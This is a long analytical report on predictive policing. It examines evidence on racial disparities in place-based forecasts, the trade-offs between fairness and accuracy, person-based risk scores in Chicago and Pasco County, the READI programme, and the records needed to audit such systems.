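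In 25 of the 38 jurisdictions, the 5% of census block groups (areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people) with the most predictions had a higher share of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The same was true of Latino residents in 21 jurisdictions and of white residents in eight. In the 5% with the fewest predictions, white residents were over-represented in 28 jurisdictions and Black residents in six. Low-income households were over-represented in the block groups with the most predictions in 27 jurisdictions.

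Some individual figures are extreme. In Jacksonville, Texas, one block group of 1,810 people received 12,187 predictions in under two years, about 19 a day. In Elgin, Illinois, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had more than double the city's average share of Latino residents. In Gizmodo's version of the story, the deputy police chief there called this "policing bias-by-proxy".

In a typical jurisdiction, though, the link was weak. The median correlation between a block group's predictions and its share of Black residents was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the overall pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping centre car parks and sports fields in affluent white areas, and the method attributed them to the people living nearby.

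Block groups are also much larger than prediction boxes. The journalists therefore looked at individual blocks within 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. These included 46 mostly white block groups, and in 36 of those, the predictions fell most often on blocks with higher percentages of Black or Latino residents. The main analysis may therefore understate the disparity in some places.

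The journalists also tried to find out whether the predictions led to arrests, and sent more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies. Eleven supplied arrest data, and arrest rates in their predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. The most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than their jurisdictions overall, but this was consistent with police having worked there heavily all along. Almost no department released records of when officers visited the predicted areas, so The Markup could not say whether any particular arrest resulted from a prediction.

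Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said that Jacksonville had accidentally created extra shifts, and that some reports for at least 20 departments were generated for internal testing after those departments had stopped using the software. The journalists had already removed predictions outside the confirmed dates of use. They kept Jacksonville's predictions because PredPol had delivered them, though the city's totals don't reliably reflect normal use.

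MacDonald's main defence was that the software has no demographic data, and that areas got more boxes because residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". As the Bogotá simulation showed, more reporting doesn't necessarily mean more crime. The reporting argument also doesn't cover the nearly 9,600 predictions the software made for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, because police mostly discover such offences themselves. MacDonald replied that the company advises agencies not to include these offences but leaves the decision to them.

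He did identify a gap in the analysis. Surya Mattu, one of the journalists, told Numlock News that they had compared the targeted areas with each jurisdiction overall, and acknowledged that crime is not spread evenly. The analysis shows that predictions fell more heavily on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods, but not whether this disparity was larger than the difference in crime. A city can get closer to an answer by calculating each area's predictions per victim-reported crime as well as per resident.

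### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares the people arrested on days when officers used the ETAS algorithm's map with those arrested on days when they used an analyst's map. A random draw decided which map officers got each day, whereas The Markup had no random assignment to work with. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

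| Division | Arrests, analyst days | Arrests, algorithm days | Black, Latino and white shares, analyst days | Black, Latino and white shares, algorithm days | Arrests inside boxes, analyst then algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 | 1,092 | 12%, 69%, 20% | 11%, 69%, 20% | 33, 61 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 | 1,531 | 15%, 57%, 28% | 15%, 57%, 28% | 34, 57 |
| Southwest | 2,840 | 2,702 | 66%, 30%, 4% | 67%, 30%, 3% | 102, 208 |

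The figures for North Hollywood's algorithm days are scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days. Across the three divisions, the racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time.

The division-wide comparison could hardly have shown a large difference, because only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days were made inside the boxes. Even if everyone arrested inside a box on algorithm days had been Black, the Black share of all arrests would have been less than three percentage points higher.

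Inside the boxes, arrests nearly doubled on algorithm days, from 169 to 326. Black people made up 49% of those arrested there on analyst days and 56% on algorithm days. That difference was not statistically significant, but with so few arrests the test would probably have missed any difference smaller than about ten percentage points.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar on algorithm and control days in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower on algorithm days in Foothill. But the crime counts look too high. The paper lists 1,937 crimes in Southwest's boxes over 117 algorithm days. The department recorded about 180,000 crimes a year across 21 divisions, so an average division would have about 2,700 in 117 days. Boxes covering 1.3% of the land could hardly contain 70% of those crimes.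 If the counts cover a longer period for both algorithm and control days, the comparison may still hold, but the rates themselves are unreliable.

Even a perfect version of this test would compare only two ways of choosing where to patrol. If the analysts' maps already led to too many arrests of Black residents, software that reproduced the same proportions would pass. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether arrests are biased. They also note that arrests are a small part of policing. Los Angeles officers had about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, and about 24,000 (1.6%) of these were arrests. Extra stops that ended without an arrest would not appear in the results. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts of reported property crime, and say pessimism may be warranted about software that uses arrests or offences that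 depend on officers' discretion.

### Crime prevented and arrests made in the same boxes

Jabri measured both crime and arrests in the same prediction boxes, in an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. Until 20 November 2019, day-shift officers received PredPol boxes based on five types of incident. The department then added two types of burglary, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places that were on officers' lists at the time with similar places that were not. Jabri also adjusted for each box's recent crime and fixed characteristics.

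Boxes had about 2.9 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift when they were on officers' lists, compared with an average of 9.3. With 24 boxes in each police district, that is about one crime prevented every 14 district shifts. Crime did not rise in the surrounding squares, and when Jabri counted them too, the fall was 4.8 crimes per 1,000.

The effect on arrests depended on race and on the type of offence:

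| Arrests per 1,000 boxes per shift | White: expected without the patrols | White: estimated change | Black: expected without the patrols | Black: estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence, in the boxes | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Serious violence, including surrounding squares | 0.94 | −0.64 | 1.95 | +0.47 |
| Serious property crime, in the boxes | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.27 | −0.89 |

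For violence, the racial difference in the proportional change in arrests was statistically significant in the boxes and surrounding squares (p = 0.019) and borderline in the boxes alone (p = 0.085). Most of the difference came from fewer arrests of white people, and the changes for Black people could easily be zero. Jabri detected no racial difference for property crime, but found signs of more traffic incidents and a disproportionate increase in traffic arrests of Black people (p = 0.047). The traffic result is the most relevant to concerns about biased enforcement because officers have the most discretion in traffic stops.

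These estimates are imprecise. Taken literally, the property crime figures mean that the patrols eliminated arrests of white people altogether. Jabri had no records of where officers went, and inferred their presence partly from a rise in reports of gunfire. The study is still stronger evidence on race than the Los Angeles comparison, because it measures what happened inside the boxes. It suggests that patrols can both prevent crime and widen the racial gap in arrests. Jabri's data included victims' race, but the study splits only the arrests by race, so it doesn't show which racial groups benefited from the crime prevention.

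### Amnesty's findings on British forces

British evidence on who gets the extra policing is much less detailed. *Automated Racism*, a February 2025 report by Amnesty International UK, found that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the country's total, use predictive systems. They include the Metropolitan Police, West Midlands and Essex. According to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*, the systems cover both places and named individuals. Amnesty argues that they rely on data from discriminatory policing, direct more policing at poor and racialised communities, and breach the UK's human rights obligations.

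The racial difference in policing that concerns Amnesty appears in stop-and-search figures. *Policing should not serve to divide us* (Singh, 2025) reports 24.5 stops and searches for every 1,000 Black people in the year to March 2023. National figures like this can't show how much forecasting software adds to the number of searches, because officers also search people without a forecast. A force could find out by publishing its stops inside and outside forecast areas, on days when officers had the map and days when they did not. The crime map of England and Wales that the government announced six months after Amnesty's report would be a good opportunity to collect these figures from the start.

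### A perfect forecast with twice the stops

Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, with 10,000 residents each. Everyone in East is Black and everyone in West is white. The software forecasts 400 burglaries in East and 200 in West, and the police record exactly those numbers. The department assigns five patrol hours per forecast burglary, so East gets 2,000 hours and West gets 1,000. In both districts, officers stop one person every five patrol hours, and one stop in 20 turns up evidence of a crime.

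| Measure | East | West | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded burglaries per forecast burglary | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Patrol hours per recorded burglary | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Share of stops that find evidence | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Patrol hours per 1,000 residents | 200 | 100 | No |
| Stops per 1,000 residents | 40 | 20 | No |
| Stops per 1,000 residents that find nothing | 38 | 19 | No |
| Recorded burglaries per 1,000 residents | 40 | 20 | No |

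The first row is calibration, meaning that a forecast of a given size is equally reliable for every group. The fourth is demographic parity, which here means that every group gets the same amount of patrol per resident. The sixth is close to equal false positive rates, since it compares how often police stop people who have done nothing wrong.

No adjustment to the software can make every row equal, because the measures are linked:

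stops per resident = stops per patrol hour × patrol hours per recorded crime × recorded crimes per resident

For East this is 0.2 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.04, and for West it is 0.2 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.02. If the first two factors are equal but recorded crime differs, stops per resident must differ too. A city can calculate all three factors from its own records. A gap in the first factor points to how officers behave, a gap in the second to how the department allocates patrols, and a gap in the third to the crime records.

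When districts are racially mixed, the gap between groups is smaller than the gap between districts. If Black residents made up 80% of East and 20% of West, and officers stopped people in proportion to each group's share of the district's population, there would be 36 stops per 1,000 Black residents and 24 per 1,000 white residents, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.

The equal rows also depend on which burglaries are recorded. If victims report 60% of burglaries in East and 30% in West, both districts have about 667 actual burglaries. East then gets three patrol hours per actual burglary and West gets 1.5, even though the forecast matches the records perfectly.

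### What evening out patrols costs

Suppose the city gives each district 1,500 patrol hours, and that each 100 hours prevents 0.5% of a district's burglaries. East loses 500 hours, so it has 100 fewer stops and ten more burglaries. West has 100 more stops and five fewer burglaries, so the city as a whole has five more burglaries. Residents of East might reasonably prefer either allocation.

Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018) built this trade-off into an ETAS-type model in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. For each racial group, they calculated the share of its members living in a flagged square on an average day. Their unfairness score, F, is the sum of the squared differences between groups. Fitting a model normally means choosing the parameters that make the recorded crimes most likely, as measured by a log-likelihood L. The penalised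 version maximises L − χF, where χ sets how much fairness counts.

The researchers set χ at 100 million because they were squaring tiny differences. If 1% of Black residents and 0.5% of white residents live in flagged squares, F is 0.000025 and the penalty is 2,500. The fitting process will produce a much worse match to past crime if that avoids such a large penalty. The model also needs data on how many people of each race live in each area, which PredPol says its product doesn't use.

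They trained the model on Indianapolis crime from 2012 and tested it on 2013, flagging 50 squares a day, each 300 metres on a side. Without the penalty, Black residents would have received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. The penalty made patrols close to even, although Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more for aggravated assault and burglary.

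The penalty made the model much less accurate, lowering its PAI by 23% to 71% depending on the type of crime. The penalised model's PAI was still 6 to 15, far better than random. The researchers suggest that it may also beat human analysts, whose PAI in Los Angeles was below 3, but scores from different cities aren't comparable.

A different method gave a similar result in a hypothetical example by the criminologist Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*. When patrols were matched to the residential population, the patrolled areas contained 17 crimes instead of 30. Patrols stop only some of the crime in a flagged area, so if they prevent a quarter of it, they would prevent about three fewer crimes. Wheeler considers the loss from perfect equality too great and proposes a more modest goal, that a forecast should not make existing racial disparities worse.

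PredPol did not adopt the penalised model. MacDonald told The Markup that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods where residents are most often victims of crime. The company had not given the study to its police customers either. MacDonald said this was because the research was independent of PredPol, but two of the authors sat on its board.

### Neighbourhoods that could lose protection

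MacDonald had a commercial interest in that answer, but the argument is serious, because residents of high-crime neighbourhoods are also the main victims of crime there. In the example, East still has twice as many burglaries per resident as West despite getting twice the patrols, and evening out the patrols would widen that gap. Mohler, Raje and colleagues warn that where there really are more victims, their penalty would introduce its own bias by diverting police from people who need them. They also describe poor Black and Hispanic areas where officers go from call to call and residents complain of slow responses.

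In *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, the journalist Singal accuses critics of PredPol of treating residents of dangerous neighbourhoods as helpless, without preferences or politics of their own. He says he doesn't know whether PredPol works. That matters because ending the patrols would leave residents less protected only if the patrols were preventing crime. Jabri's study and the Pittsburgh trial suggest that such patrols can prevent crime, but an ordinary hot spot map might provide much of the benefit.

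The argument is also much stronger for patrol time than for stops. If a marked car deters burglars by being there, officers in East could patrol for the same 2,000 hours but make one stop every ten hours instead of every five. East would then have 20 stops per 1,000 residents, the same as West. However, some of the deterrence may come from the stops themselves. A department can test that by varying the instructions officers get, as Philadelphia did with marked and unmarked cars.

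None of the studies above asked residents of the flagged areas what they wanted. A city that surveys victims could, for little extra cost, ask separately whether people want to see officers more often and whether they want officers to stop more people. Someone whose home was just burgled and whose son gets stopped every month may answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

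## Judging risk scores for individuals

A person-based risk score is a forecast about a named individual. When no crime occurs in a prediction box, the department has wasted part of a shift, but when someone is wrongly scored as high risk, the score can lead police to visit their home or affect how a prosecutor treats them. Such errors are common because serious violence is rare even among people with long police records.

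### Twelve wrong names for each right one

Suppose a city has 300,000 residents, and 0.5% of them, or 1,500, will be involved in serious violence over the next 18 months. A model flags 80% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 1,200 people correctly and 14,925 of the other 298,500 residents wrongly. Only about 7% of the roughly 16,100 people flagged will be involved in serious violence.

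The score is still informative, since someone on the list is about 70 times as likely to be involved in violence as someone off it (7.4% against 0.1%). But the list has about 12 wrong names for each right one, and an officer can't tell which are right. For half the names to be right, the model would have to flag only 0.4% of the residents who won't be involved in violence, instead of 5%.

A city can also flag only the highest scores, which makes the list more accurate but misses more people. The second row of the table below assumes a stricter cut-off that catches 30% of the 1,500 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The last two rows come from a real test in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022), which used Chicago police records to forecast who would become a shooting victim in the 18 months from April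 2018.

| List | Names | Right | Precision | Share of all cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example city, long list | 16,125 | 1,200 | 7% | 20% |
| Example city, stricter cut-off | 1,943 | 450 | 23% | 70% |
| Chicago, top 4,244 | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Chicago, top 500 | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 98% |

Cutting the Chicago list from 4,244 names to 500 raised its precision by only five percentage points and removed 403 of the 486 shooting victims on it. A short list suits an expensive programme with few places, but it can't reduce a city's total number of victims by much. Even if a programme had prevented every shooting among the 500, Chicago would have had 2% fewer victims.

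### How Chicago built its list

Chicago's police received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the Strategic Subject List and its successor. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology wrote the models, and the department matched the scores to names.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. That version had only two inputs, both based on who had been arrested with whom. A man had a first-degree link if police had arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim. He had a second-degree link if someone arrested with him had also been arrested with the victim. The model added up the links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated the man's risk of being killed. For people with many links, the estimate reached thousands of times the general public's risk. The researchers didn't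 trust numbers that large, so they capped the score at "500+".

Each police district was to get the names of the 20 people with its highest scores, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central office then changed some of the names using its own intelligence. The resulting list, issued on 26 March 2013, had 426 people.

Later versions used more inputs and covered far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version had eight:

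- age at latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- past incidents as a shooting victim
- past incidents as a victim of aggravated assault or battery
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a non-violent misdemeanour. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, equal to about 15% of the city's population. Someone who had survived a shooting but never been arrested had no score, because the department gave identification numbers only to people it had arrested. The sixth version, launched in January 2019 under a new name, no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation and sorted people into risk tiers.

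### More arrests, no fewer shootings

The department gave its district commanders no specific instructions about what to do with the 426 people on the list. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders sent officers to contact them, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people if they noticed them, and the other five districts did some of both. In one district, the commander or a stand-in visited listed people with a representative of a non-profit that arranges services, and told them they were at risk of being killed. Saunders and colleagues sat in on 48 presentations at the department's CompStat meetings, and presenters did not mention the list in more than two-thirds of them.

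Chicago would not choose at random who went on the list, so the researchers compared the 426 people on it with people who had similar scores and arrest histories but had been left off. Such people existed because the central office's changes had kept some high scorers off the list. Over the following year, listed people were about 50% more likely to have an officer record a contact with them. They were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, which was the only significant difference in gun violence.

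That last figure rests on nine people, compared with five in the matched group, and does not show that the list provoked shootings. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. The list may therefore have helped to solve some cases, though it was built to predict who would be killed. This use could also create a feedback loop, because later versions counted arrests for violence, and officers who looked first at high scorers could raise those people's next scores.

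Homicides across the city had begun to fall before the list started in March 2013. They fell by about four a month after that, but Saunders and colleagues found falls just as large when they reran the analysis as if the list had started in each of the six months before.

Three of the 426 people on the list were among Chicago's 405 homicide victims that year. Their homicide rate was more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record, but 423 of them were not killed. In 2015 the model's developers reported a much better result for a later version, with 29% of the top 400 people involved in gun violence over 18 months. That figure counted offenders as well as victims. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, and the department announced that it was already using the fifth when RAND published its findings on the first.

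### What the inspector general found

In January 2020 the Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the police department's risk scores were unreliable as a basis for police work. The department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept their old scores, and people first arrested in 2017 had none. Some records also contained errors, such as a missing age at latest arrest or criminal activity dated after the person's death.

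Commanders misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of scored people were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. The only training material for commanders described the third version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training at all.

Every sworn officer could look up the scores, whether or not the job required it. The county sheriff's office received scores under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received them with case records, and the mayor's office saw references to them in email briefings about shootings. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Senior staff nevertheless told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access.

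The department used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which were meant to connect people at risk with social services. Under the department's rules, a person who received one could face harsher charges if arrested again. The office warned that, because the score counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, the police may in effect have punished people for unproven crimes. District commanders may also have used scores to pick people for a programme of tougher prosecution.

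The police closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ended. They had no plan to pay for it themselves and could not have run it alone because the institute had never given them the algorithm. The office advised them to delete the scores from their databases and make sure that outside agencies no longer had them.

### Pasco County's home visits

In Pasco County, Florida, most of the harm from the sheriff's office programme came from what deputies did with the names it produced. The programme began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led a public records case over it. A Florida appeal court ruled that the office had broken state law by withholding documents about the programme.

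A Florida sheriff's office used a simple algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. The plaintiffs' lawyer called it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* reports that the office also labelled school pupils "at risk". According to the programme's documents, one D grade in a semester or three or four absences in a quarter was enough for the label, and being the victim of a personal crime also counted.

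Deputies visited flagged people several times a month. In *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, describes deputies looking for reasons to fine families, such as long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and tinted car windows. The firm obtained an email in which a deputy described the aim as getting people "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year. One plaintiff told FOX 13 News that deputies banged on the windows while his young daughter hid in a closet.

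Most of these details come from the plaintiffs' side, but the sheriff's office conceded the central legal points. On 4 December 2024, just before the trial was due to start, it agreed to a settlement. Institute for Justice (2025) says that one of the four plaintiffs was on the list and the other three were parents of listed children. They received $105,000 between them, which WFLA, a local television station, reported would come from a risk fund run by the state's sheriffs' association. The office admitted violating three parts of the US Constitution:

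- **Fourth Amendment:** anyone may walk up and knock on a door, but the checks went beyond that.
- **First Amendment:** the checks interfered with people's right to associate with their own family.
- **Fourteenth Amendment:** the checks interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty without due process.

The sheriff also promised never to restart the programme, and the federal court can enforce the agreement.

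A more accurate algorithm would not have solved the problem, because fining a mother for long grass does nothing to stop her son from committing burglary, even if the forecast about him is right.

### Predicting victims and predicting offenders

Chicago's score combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot. The two risks call for different responses, and one is harder to measure than the other.

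In the early 2010s, police in Chicago made an arrest in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings and under half of homicides. A model meant to predict offenders has to learn from arrests, so its data leave out most people who shoot someone. Suppose two groups of 10,000 men each include 100 shooters, and police arrest 12 in the first group and six in the second. A model trained on those arrests will rate the first group as twice as dangerous. If the police behave the same way next year, the forecasts will also look accurate when the city tests them against new arrests.

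Gunshot victims are much easier to count than shooters, because most victims go to hospital and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot wounds to the police. Heller and colleagues therefore predicted who would be shot instead of who would shoot. They trained a boosted-tree model, like HunchLab's, on two decades of police records, with more than 1,400 inputs covering each person's arrests, past victimisation and associates. They tested it on 327,181 people, with data from a later period than its training data.

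The records over-represented Black residents, who appeared four times as often as white residents although each group made up about a third of the city. The forecasts were still right on average for Black and white people, and slightly too high for Hispanic people with the highest scores. Biased inputs distorted the forecasts less here because the outcome was well measured. The model can still rank individuals wrongly within each group.

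The model also gave no score to a third of the city's shooting victims, because they had too little contact with the police. It scored 78% of Black male victims but half or fewer of the victims in other groups. The 4,244 people with the highest scores included almost no women, so a programme that used only this list would probably miss many victims of domestic shootings.

An ordinary regression with ten inputs, which a city's own analyst could build, did nearly as well as the full model. Its top 4,244 names included 419 victims, compared with 486 for the full model.

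Heller and colleagues advise against using these scores to direct policing. They found no basis for treating a likely victim as a likely offender, and using the scores that way would put people under suspicion because they were in danger.

### The READI jobs and therapy trial

Chicago has also tested giving the names to organisations that offer help. READI (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) offered men at high risk of gun violence 18 months of paid, supported work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking that leads to violence. Community organisations ran the programme in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. They received names from an algorithm similar to the one above, which here predicted who would be a victim of gun crime or be arrested for it. The organisations passed no information about the men to the police.

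In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023), Bhatt, Heller and colleagues randomly assigned 2,456 men to either an offer of a place in the programme or a control group that could use any other services available. The men were identified by the algorithm, by outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, or by staff at prisons and the local jail.

All three routes found men in great danger. The control group suffered about 11 shootings and homicides per 100 men over 20 months. Men referred by the algorithm had higher predicted risk than those referred by outreach workers (14% against 9%), but the two groups had similar rates of gun violence. Outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in the police records.

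The researchers had chosen their main measure before seeing any results. It combined shootings of participants, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. It did not change significantly. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) gives the separate results for men who took part:

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Referred by outreach workers |
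|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% fewer, not significant after adjustment (p = 0.13) | 79% fewer, significant |
| Participants shot or killed | 12% fewer, not significant | 43% fewer, significant |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% more, not significant | Small fall, not significant |

The adjustment for multiple comparisons matters because a study that tests several outcomes is more likely to find at least one apparent effect by chance. The results for outreach referrals remained significant after the adjustment, and the researchers had planned that comparison in advance.

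The trial found no significant effect for men referred by the algorithm. Only 37% of those offered a place started the programme, compared with 78% of outreach referrals, partly because the men the algorithm picked were hard to find. At 37% take-up, a trial needs more than four times as many men as at 78% to detect the same benefit to participants. The result therefore does not show that the programme fails for men picked by an algorithm, but there is no good evidence that it works for them either.

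Among the men outreach workers referred, violence fell mostly in those the algorithm also rated as high risk. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so another trial would need to confirm it. If one does, a city could ask outreach workers for names and use the score to decide whom to offer a place first.

The Crime Lab estimates that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times its cost, which implies that it cost roughly $46,000 per participant. Most of the saving comes from the estimated fall in shooting arrests, which is large but uncertain. The pandemic interrupted the programme and reduced the number of men in the trial.

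### Focused deterrence

The R Street Institute and the criminologists Braga and Weisburd both rate focused deterrence well. In a 2012 review cited by Saunders and colleagues, Braga and Weisburd pooled the results of earlier studies and found that pairing a direct warning with an offer of support was promising for reducing crime.

This evidence does not support buying a scoring system. In the programmes Braga and Weisburd reviewed, police and community members picked the participants by hand. Most of the studies measured crime across a whole community rather than following the people who were warned. They therefore can't show whether an individual warning changes the behaviour of someone an algorithm picked. In Chicago's 2013 pilot, only one district combined a warning with an offer of services. It did so for fewer than 5% of the people on the list, and RAND could not track whether any of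 them received services.

Outreach programmes without a police warning have a more mixed record. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* describes an evaluation of Safe Streets in Baltimore that found no sustained fall in shootings. Participants in a Chicago programme were no less likely to be shot. Those who completed it were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, but men who finish a programme may differ from those who drop out.

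### How the response sets the cost of a mistake

Heller and colleagues' list of 500 had five wrong names for every right one. Using such a list makes sense only if the good done for one person outweighs the harm done to five others. The same list can pass or fail depending on the response:

- **A job and therapy:** the five wrongly chosen men get paid work they might have wanted anyway. The main cost is money, and places that other men could have used. There is also some risk of stigma, or even danger, if people learn why the programme chose them.
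- **A monthly visit by officers:** the 417 people wrongly listed would get about 5,000 visits a year between them. Neighbours would see some of these visits, and families would have to live with them.
- **Tougher charges:** a wrongly listed person who is later arrested for something minor could spend longer in jail because of a forecast that was never right.

For the first response, a city can estimate how much a place in a programme is worth. Heller and colleagues put the cost to society of each gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. If a programme halved the risk of being shot for the 500 people they ranked highest, it would prevent about 41 shootings, which would justify spending up to $190,900 per person. No programme has been shown to achieve this for people chosen by an algorithm. If the reduction were 12%, the uncertain estimate for all READI participants, the benefit would be about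 $46,000 per person, roughly what READI cost. Any fall in shootings by participants would add to the benefit.

Saunders and colleagues make a similar point about setting the cut-off. Flagging only people who are more likely than not to be true cases treats a missed case and a wrong flag as equally bad. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a wrong flag, the cut-off falls to about 9%. That cut-off might be reasonable for a job offer, but hardly for a home visit by armed officers. A city should therefore choose the response before setting the cut-off.

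### Person scoring now

Chicago, Pasco County and Los Angeles (which ended its LASER programme in 2019) have given up the best-known American schemes for scoring individuals, but police still score people. Some of the systems Amnesty International UK counted in 2025 assess named individuals, and Avon and Somerset Police has models for offenders and for children at risk of exploitation. The EU has banned some predictions about individuals.

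One of the initial projects for the planned crime map of England and Wales analyses networks of offenders. Chicago's first list, which missed nearly all of the year's homicide victims, also came from a network of people arrested together. Before it supplies any names to police, the government should say publicly whether the project will produce lists of individuals, who will receive them, and what the recipients may do with them.

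### Checks for a city

A city can run a silent test of a person-based score. The analyst saves a dated list of names and counts how many of them became victims over the next 18 months. The same test should cover a list from outreach workers and a list produced by a simple rule, such as one based on recent gunshot injuries and arrests. If the analyst learns that someone is in immediate danger, the city needs a way to warn that person, even if doing so makes the test less accurate.

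Smaller cities will struggle to tell a good score from a mediocre one. A list of 500 names in Chicago is equivalent, by population, to about 56 in a city of 300,000. If the score worked as well there, about nine of the 56 would be shot within 18 months, but the number could be anywhere from four to 15 by chance alone. Several cities would have to pool their results to get a clear answer.

Some checks need no statistics. Each score should have an expiry date, so that a person doesn't keep a high score for two years because the software stopped updating. The database should log everyone who looks up a name, and the department should keep scores out of arrest reports because it can't control who reads those reports. The city should ask for separate scores for victims and offenders, which Chicago's officers did not have.

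## Auditing a system in use and closing one down

A silent test measures a forecast before anyone acts on it. The system can still fail years later, when a data source stops supplying data, the analyst who wrote the code leaves or staff stop opening the list. An audit of a system in use checks for these failures, but auditors need records that the department has kept throughout.

### The records an audit needs

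| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| An inventory of every model, with its purpose, its users and whether it is live, in testing or retired | Which models affect people now? |
| Each prediction, saved with its date and model version | What did staff see at the time? |
| Outcomes, such as later crimes or confirmed cases of exploitation | Was the prediction right? |
| The patrol visits or casework that followed | Did anyone act on it? |
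| A version history covering code, inputs, training data and settings | Why did the scores change? |
| A named owner | Who has to explain the model, and who can switch it off? |

An auditor can test most of these at once by picking ten old predictions at random and asking the department to reproduce them with the data and model version used at the time. If it can't, nobody can properly investigate a complaint about a past score.

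Even a list of the models in use can be hard to get. Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol, says on its *Data science* web page that it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013. Journalists counted at least 23. The force released performance data for 13, and when someone asked in June 2025 which predictive models were in use, it listed nine, three of which only look for crimes that staff have misfiled as non-crimes. The counts cover different periods and may all be correct, but a resident could not tell from them which models were running in any given year. By contrast, West Midlands Police told a similar enquirer that it was using four machine learning models, and pointed to ethics committee papers on a public website.

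The Avon and Somerset page also states that none of the force's analytics assess how likely a person is to commit a crime, but the force's list of nine includes a model described as "Risk of reoffending".

### The Think Family Database

In 2015 Bristol City Council and the police set up a joint data team, Insight Bristol, under Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent. Its Think Family Database, launched in 2016, combines police, school, housing, benefits and health records on close to half a million current and former residents. It was meant to let a social worker see that a child who had started missing school had also recently witnessed domestic abuse. The most detailed account is Wilding and Burgess's *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, an investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED based on hundreds of pages of released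 documents.

The team then added risk scores. The child sexual exploitation model started with known risk factors in police data, such as going missing. A predictive model, trained on data about roughly 1,000 children known to have been sexually abused, then searched the wider database for similar children. Staff saw a score from 1 to 100. A second model, introduced in 2019, scored the risk of criminal exploitation, such as being drawn into drug dealing.

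The project won a public sector award in 2019, according to OECD OPSI, an international observatory of government innovation. In 2021 the council put the sexual exploitation model's precision at about 80%. The model was flagging around 450 children, so *How a police and council database is predicting if your child* (Hurfurt, 2021) estimated that it had wrongly flagged about 90. Hurfurt works for Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance.

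The 80% figure is weak evidence that the model helped. Davies recalls that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers, and a model can reach high precision by listing children whom staff have already identified. An auditor would want the precision for the other children on the list.

The model later got worse. The police wanted one model for all five council areas in their territory, but the other councils had not agreed to share their data. So the force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on its own records of victims and offenders. Council staff then found that children they considered vulnerable were missing from the results. One employee wrote in an email that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than people who had committed burglaries.

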